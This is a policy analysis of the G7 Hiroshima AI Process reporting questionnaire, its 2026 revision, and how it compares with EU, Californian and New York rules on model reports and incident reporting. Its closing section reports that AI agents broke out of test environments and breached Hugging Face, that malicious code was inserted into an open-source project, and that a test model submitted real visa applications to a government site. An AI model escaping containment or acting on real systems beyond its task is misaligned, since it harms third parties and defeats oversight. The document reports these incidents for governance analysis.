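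The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) from the lobby group Business at OECD, issued the day before the first deadline, praises the questionnaire as a "common format" that can help people compare how companies reduce risk. It also describes the sharing as voluntary and "at the discretion of individual organizations". This could mean that organisations decide whether to take part, which would still allow comparison, or that they decide what to include, which mostly would not.

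In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (2025), da Mota, Hall and Osborne pointed out that an organisation could make false statements on the form or report poor practices and still receive the HAIP Brand. They proposed that governments make submissions compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and that a council drawn from several sectors review them. These changes would address the complaint about accuracy, but they would remove the voluntary basis that had attracted many of the participants.

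The OECD could make companies easier to compare without scoring them, though much of the dispute treats comparison and scoring as the same thing. If it asked for the release date of each model and the date of its model report, readers could see any delay at a glance, and the company could still explain it in its own words. Bogen and colleagues propose a similar approach, with a mix of structured and open questions, some quantitative measures, and a label for practices that are only planned. The Japanese side preferred guidance. Tokyo College's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) advises organisations to be honest about their current situation and improve steadily rather than aim for perfect compliance.

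### Which releases count: Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Two disputes from the very weeks in which companies were filing their submissions show what the undefined term "significant releases" allows in practice.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter item from the time, said the model was by many accounts the best in the world and called its release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It was referring to promises Google had made to the US government. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) cited similar promises from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published one a week later.

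Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a governance expert who called the card "meager". Google explained that it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promises a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series is generally available. By 9 May, the company had revised the card to include information on the March version, according to the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Google, 2025).

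The Code does not exempt experimental models. People outside Google could use this one, and Google called it its most advanced model for complex tasks, so the release was very likely significant. Google has a better defence on timing, because Action 3 sets no deadline. Its OECD submission, dated two days after the card, doesn't settle the timing question. When asked how its reports reflect new significant releases, Google cited its annual Responsible AI Progress Report, but an annual report can't inform people about a model on the day they start using it.

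On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, which did better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it published no system card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025).

OpenAI's submission to the OECD is dated 15 April, the day after it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "typically" publishes system cards for significant releases "that advance the frontier of capabilities or that present novel net-new risks". The answer was candid, since it matched what OpenAI had just done, but it is narrower than Action 3, which covers *all* new significant releases. OpenAI had published a card for GPT-4.5, which GPT-4.1 beat at coding, so omitting one for GPT-4.1 fits the stated practice only if "frontier" means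 the most capable model overall.

Whether a model is at the frontier matters more for catastrophic risks than for a business deciding whether to build on it. At its April launch, GPT-4.1 was available only through OpenAI's API, to developers building their own products. These are the deployers for whom Action 3 says reports should be clear. A month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported some safety results that deployers could have used at launch. The model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, which was worse than GPT-4o-mini and o3. It scored a strong 0.96 on such attempts written by people.

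### Sharing information and reporting incidents outside the questionnaire

For Action 4, the most concrete development was an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body founded in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed, so Meta took part in this exchange though it never answered the OECD. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by an advocacy group, describes three categories of information that members share:

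- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws that could compromise AI safety or security;
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or their manipulation;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. These match well with the risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards in Action 4. The recipients match less well, because Action 4 also names governments, civil society and academia. It is unclear how, or how much, members have used the agreement.

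The agreement is also not a system for reporting incidents, which the Forum treats as a separate activity. A member could honour it fully without ever telling anyone outside the industry about a failure that hurt its users. Google and Anthropic nevertheless cited it in the part of the questionnaire that deals with incidents, Google under 4e and Anthropic under 4f, and the questions are worded loosely enough to allow this.

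The Future of Life Institute also looked for published policies on reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and in November 2025 it recorded "No information found" for all five. Some may have had internal rules that they had not published. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans for safety incidents, although such plans do not necessarily require a company to tell anyone about an incident. OpenAI also said that it had used its ability to withdraw a model when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It wrote about that failure publicly, which is the kind of post-mortem its OECD submission describes.

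Most of what the companies published was about other people's misconduct. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly issued reports on criminals and state-backed groups that had misused their models. These reports are useful, and the Code encourages such sharing, but they don't cover cases where the model or the company was at fault. Anthropic had also said it would tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind had said it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both commitments depend on what a model can do, so an accident with a less capable model wouldn't trigger either of them.

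The institute did find that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, had duties to report to the authorities. None of the three had answered the OECD. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the government. The rules mainly aim to control information and would not cover most of the accidents that worry safety researchers, but they specify who must report and to whom.

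## 2026: a revised questionnaire, a second round and binding rules on the same matters

The OECD launched version 2.0 of its questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers under the French presidency. Organisations from seven countries had tested a draft. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler and more structured, and is meant especially to bring in small and medium-sized businesses.

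By then the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 also gave the largest developers legal duties on the same three matters, and New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

### Version 2.0, question by question

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, down from 39 in version 1, but nearly all have follow-ups, so the form is hardly shorter. Respondents first say whether they are model developers, application developers (who build products on models) or deployers. A label on each question shows which roles it suits. The question on training data, for example, is meant only for model developers. This addresses SIIA's 2023 complaint that some of the duties make sense for developers and others for deployers.

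Most questions now combine tick-boxes with room for free text, much as the Brookings study by Bogen and colleagues had recommended. A company can no longer answer nearly everything with a link to its own website, as Anthropic did in 2025, because it also has to tick the boxes.

Question 15 covers **model reports**. It requires a single yes or no on whether the organisation publishes reports on its systems and whether non-technical readers can understand them, so a company that publishes reports that only specialists can understand cannot answer accurately. In question 15A, respondents tick what their public documents contain from a list close to the Code's own examples. This restores the tick-boxes of the 2024 pilot, so readers can again see what those documents omit.

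The wording of 15A is loose, however. The boxes apply to documentation "for any of your AI products", so a developer that published red-teaming results for one model and nothing for the next five could still tick the box. The OECD also now asks for a "summary of results" from safety evaluations, where version 1 asked for "details and results".

Respondents to 15B can select an option saying that they usually update reports "at or before major product releases". This is the closest that the Code or either version of the questionnaire comes to setting a deadline. But "major" is undefined, and "usually" allows exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The form still has no field for the date of a model's release or of its report.

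**Incidents** are now mostly in question 3 and its four follow-ups, with a few elsewhere:

- In 2B, organisations describe how they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to trigger corrective action. Version 1 had only a yes-or-no question on using them.
- Question 3 covers whether the organisation can receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities from third parties, share them, or both.
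- In 3A, it marks which of a dozen groups have access to its reporting mechanisms, and whether always or only "as relevant". The groups include public authorities, business customers, researchers and the general public.
- 3B to 3D cover how it decides on access, how it shares "relevant information", and what type of information that is.
- Question 23 covers internal records of how it dealt with incidents. The respondent may add the point at which an incident must go to senior leaders or outside parties.

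The table in 3A is an improvement because the Code names broad groups of recipients, and version 1 let respondents choose which ones to mention. But the table doesn't distinguish between mechanisms that are "accessible" to the public because anyone can submit a report and those that are "accessible" because anyone can read the reports. A bug-reporting form on a website would be accessible only in the first sense.

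Version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire no longer has a separate question on public reporting of incidents, which was already less prominent in version 1 than in the pilot. The closest item is the "Publicly" box in 3C, which covers relevant information in general. A company that publishes software vulnerabilities but has never disclosed an accident can tick it. The OECD still doesn't ask how many incidents there were. The notes define red-teaming and AI agents but not "incident", although the OECD had published a definition of that term two years earlier.

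The questions on governance policies have improved most. In version 1, a developer could answer every question without revealing that it had no frontier safety framework. Question 1 now has a box for capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and in 1A the organisation explains how it decides that a severe risk is "unreasonable". In 2A it describes who has the authority to deploy a model, on what evidence and with whose approval. In question 21 and its follow-up, it distinguishes bodies that advise from those that decide, and says who is finally accountable. These questions are more specific than Action 5 itself. However, version 1 had a separate question on whether the organisation publishes its risk policies, and this is now only one box in 15A.

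The revised questionnaire adds questions on **AI agents**, systems that plan and act with some autonomy. In 14A, those who build or use agents tick the controls they apply, such as limits on which tools an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", which makes this one of the few places where a respondent can easily admit to a gap. Bogen and colleagues had wanted labels separating existing practices from planned ones throughout the questionnaire.

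As in 2025, nobody checks the substance of the answers. The OECD states more bluntly than before, in the notice above its list of submissions, that it neither screens nor edits them and that organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy. An organisation could therefore still make false statements and display the HAIP Brand, as Da Mota and colleagues objected. Tick-boxes may help a little, because a tick is a plain claim that a former employee or a journalist could show to be false. That is hard to do with a paragraph about a company's commitment to safety.

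### The second round

Thirty-one organisations reported between June and September 2026, and four more had joined the OECD's list by the end of November. The list gives 2 October as the publication date for all 31 reports, so the earliest may have been published months after they were submitted.

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce reported again. Google very probably did too, judging by an unnamed American entry. The Canadian developer Cohere reported for the first time. Meta and xAI have never taken part. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI all made the pledge, but no reports from them had appeared by then.

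Nine of the 25 submissions from 2025 have not been followed by another under the same name. SoftBank is still listed, although its submission dates from April 2025 and is well past the age at which an organisation can lose its listing for not reporting. The OECD has generally been flexible about dates. It first encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, and later accepted reports up to 15 January 2027.

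The mix of organisations has changed more than their number. Ten of the 35 are French, up from none in 2025. Eight are Japanese, seven American and four Canadian, and still none are from Italy or the United Kingdom. The French presidency evidently brought in French organisations, among them the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt. The French organisations mostly use or adapt models that others have built. The G7 wrote the Code for organisations that develop large general-purpose models that compete with the leading ones, and only about five of the 35 do so.

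This affects how to read the first results. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a post of 23 November, argues that tick-boxes combined with text let readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* followed on 1 December with figures for the 31 submissions made by September:

| Practice | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 |
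| Have specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 of those 26 |
| Describe how agents fit into risk management over a system's life | 16 of 26 |
| Assess the whole system, not only the model | 8 of 26 |

The whole system here means the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. Most serious accidents with agents will depend on these, since a model can do little damage without access to anything. Eight out of 26 is therefore a low figure. It is also useful, and nobody could have extracted it from the free text of 2025. An organisation's size doesn't fully explain the result, because one of the eight has fewer than ten employees.

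The counts treat all organisations alike, even though some have a handful of internal research agents and others have agents in thousands of product releases. The finding that six organisations have no specific practices is reassuring if they are all small users of someone else's product, but alarming if one is a leading developer. The totals don't show which is the case, but readers can check the public submissions.

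### Binding rules on the same matters

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit, compared version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and the EU Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. Ségerie and Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions touch on matters the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those questions align with it strongly or partly. They call the overlap substantial and good news for companies, which can reuse their evidence.

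The two percentages multiply to about 46%, so fewer than half of all the questions have even a partial match in the EU rules. Reuse also works mainly in one direction, because a company can easily summarise a detailed EU file for the OECD, but an OECD submission, with its ticked boxes and general descriptions, would not satisfy a regulator.

The table compares the rules for the most capable models. The EU column combines the Act with the Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way to meet the Act's binding duties.

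| | G7 Code | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model report | Public; no deadline | To the EU's AI Office, normally before release; public summary where needed to manage systemic risk | Public, by the time of deployment | Public, by the time of deployment |
| Incidents | Recipients and timing left open | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; not published | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; anonymised yearly summaries | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours; yearly reports by the office |
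| Governance policy | Public; no deadline | To the AI Office; public summary where needed | Public; changes within 30 days | Public |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In August 2026, the AI Office gained its powers to enforce the EU duties on general-purpose models. The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027.

For model reports and governance policies, the American laws are close to what the G7 intended, with deadlines and penalties added. SB 53 even requires developers to state each model's release date. It also specifies which releases count, covering any new "frontier model", defined by the computing power used in training, and any substantially modified version. But SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, while Action 3 also covers bias, privacy and the everyday limitations that matter to a business choosing a model. EU law is more useful to such a business because it requires providers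 to give technical information to companies that build on their models, though providers need not give it to anyone else.

Incident reports show the main difference between the OECD's process and binding law. Under EU law, companies send incident reports to officials, who can ask questions and demand changes, but the public doesn't see the reports. Anyone can read an OECD submission, but it describes procedures, so the public can't use either document to find out what recently went wrong at a particular company.

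There are good reasons to keep reports confidential. Attackers can use a report on a new way around a model's safeguards until someone fixes the problem, and companies will write more frankly for a regulator than for their competitors. But other developers also need to learn from accidents, which was the purpose of Action 4.

Companies have begun to separate their voluntary commitments from their legal obligations. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the G7 Code beside the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go beyond the law. A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers what the company is legally bound to do under SB 53 and other laws. Both documents are relevant to Action 5.

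### What the rules caught in 2026

Several accidents with AI agents tested these arrangements in 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, mentions agents that broke out of test environments and got into other companies' systems, and an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The public learned of these accidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the victims, not through the official reporting systems.

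In the clearest case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the event did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI.

The difference comes from the definitions. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. An agent can break into another company without meeting any of these conditions, but the EU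 Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, with a five-day reporting deadline.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven ways in which such systems differ, including how far a risk must have materialised before anyone must report it. California requires reports only at a very late stage. This spares a small office trivial reports, but the state learns of a dangerous pattern only after the disaster, or from the news.

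A reader could not have predicted from OpenAI's earlier answers to the OECD where it would report this incident. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it shared information on incidents through "regulatory or legal disclosures, where required", among other channels. That was accurate, and in this case it meant a report in Brussels and none in Sacramento. Ticking the box in version 2.0 for reporting to regulators "as relevant" would be just as accurate and uninformative. Because version 2.0 has no question on particular events, a developer can also complete it without mentioning that its agents broke into another company. In question 8, the developer could truthfully tick "network isolation" as a precaution for testing even after an agent had defeated it.

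A second OpenAI case, the "wiki incident", also fell below the AI Act's threshold for a serious incident, according to Hennis (2026) in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, a post for a training firm. Hennis also writes that OpenAI has no standard for reporting misbehaviour by its models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. Misbehaviour that causes none of these has no obvious place on the list, even if it reveals a lot about the model.

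Action 4 has no such minimum, so an organisation that follows it should share what it learned from misbehaving agents even if nobody was hurt. On paper, the voluntary Code therefore covers cases that the law misses. But the phrases "work towards" and "as appropriate" let developers decide when to share and how much.

Anthropic gave an example of such sharing in October 2026, when it disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but found the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself informed the government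 and published the episode together with other unintended actions by its models.

This was at most a hazard by the OECD's definitions, since it caused none of the listed harms, and it would be hard to fit into the EU or Californian categories. Anthropic nevertheless informed the authorities and the public, the two audiences the G7 added to Action 4 in the Code. But it was slow to do so. The first applications dated from May, about five months before the public heard of them, and other developers running similar tests could have used the warning over the summer.

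In response, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage quickly, a demand that went further than any of the written rules. Within days it had assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches and other incidents to the federal government. The next day NIST and two US security agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, which Hoefer describes as voluntary.

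Faster incident reports are useful only if someone acts on them. As GovAI points out, the EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation of an incident. Neither Action 4 nor version 2.0 of the questionnaire provides for one. The investigations that followed the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited. They identified concrete lessons for building safer systems but left important questions unanswered.
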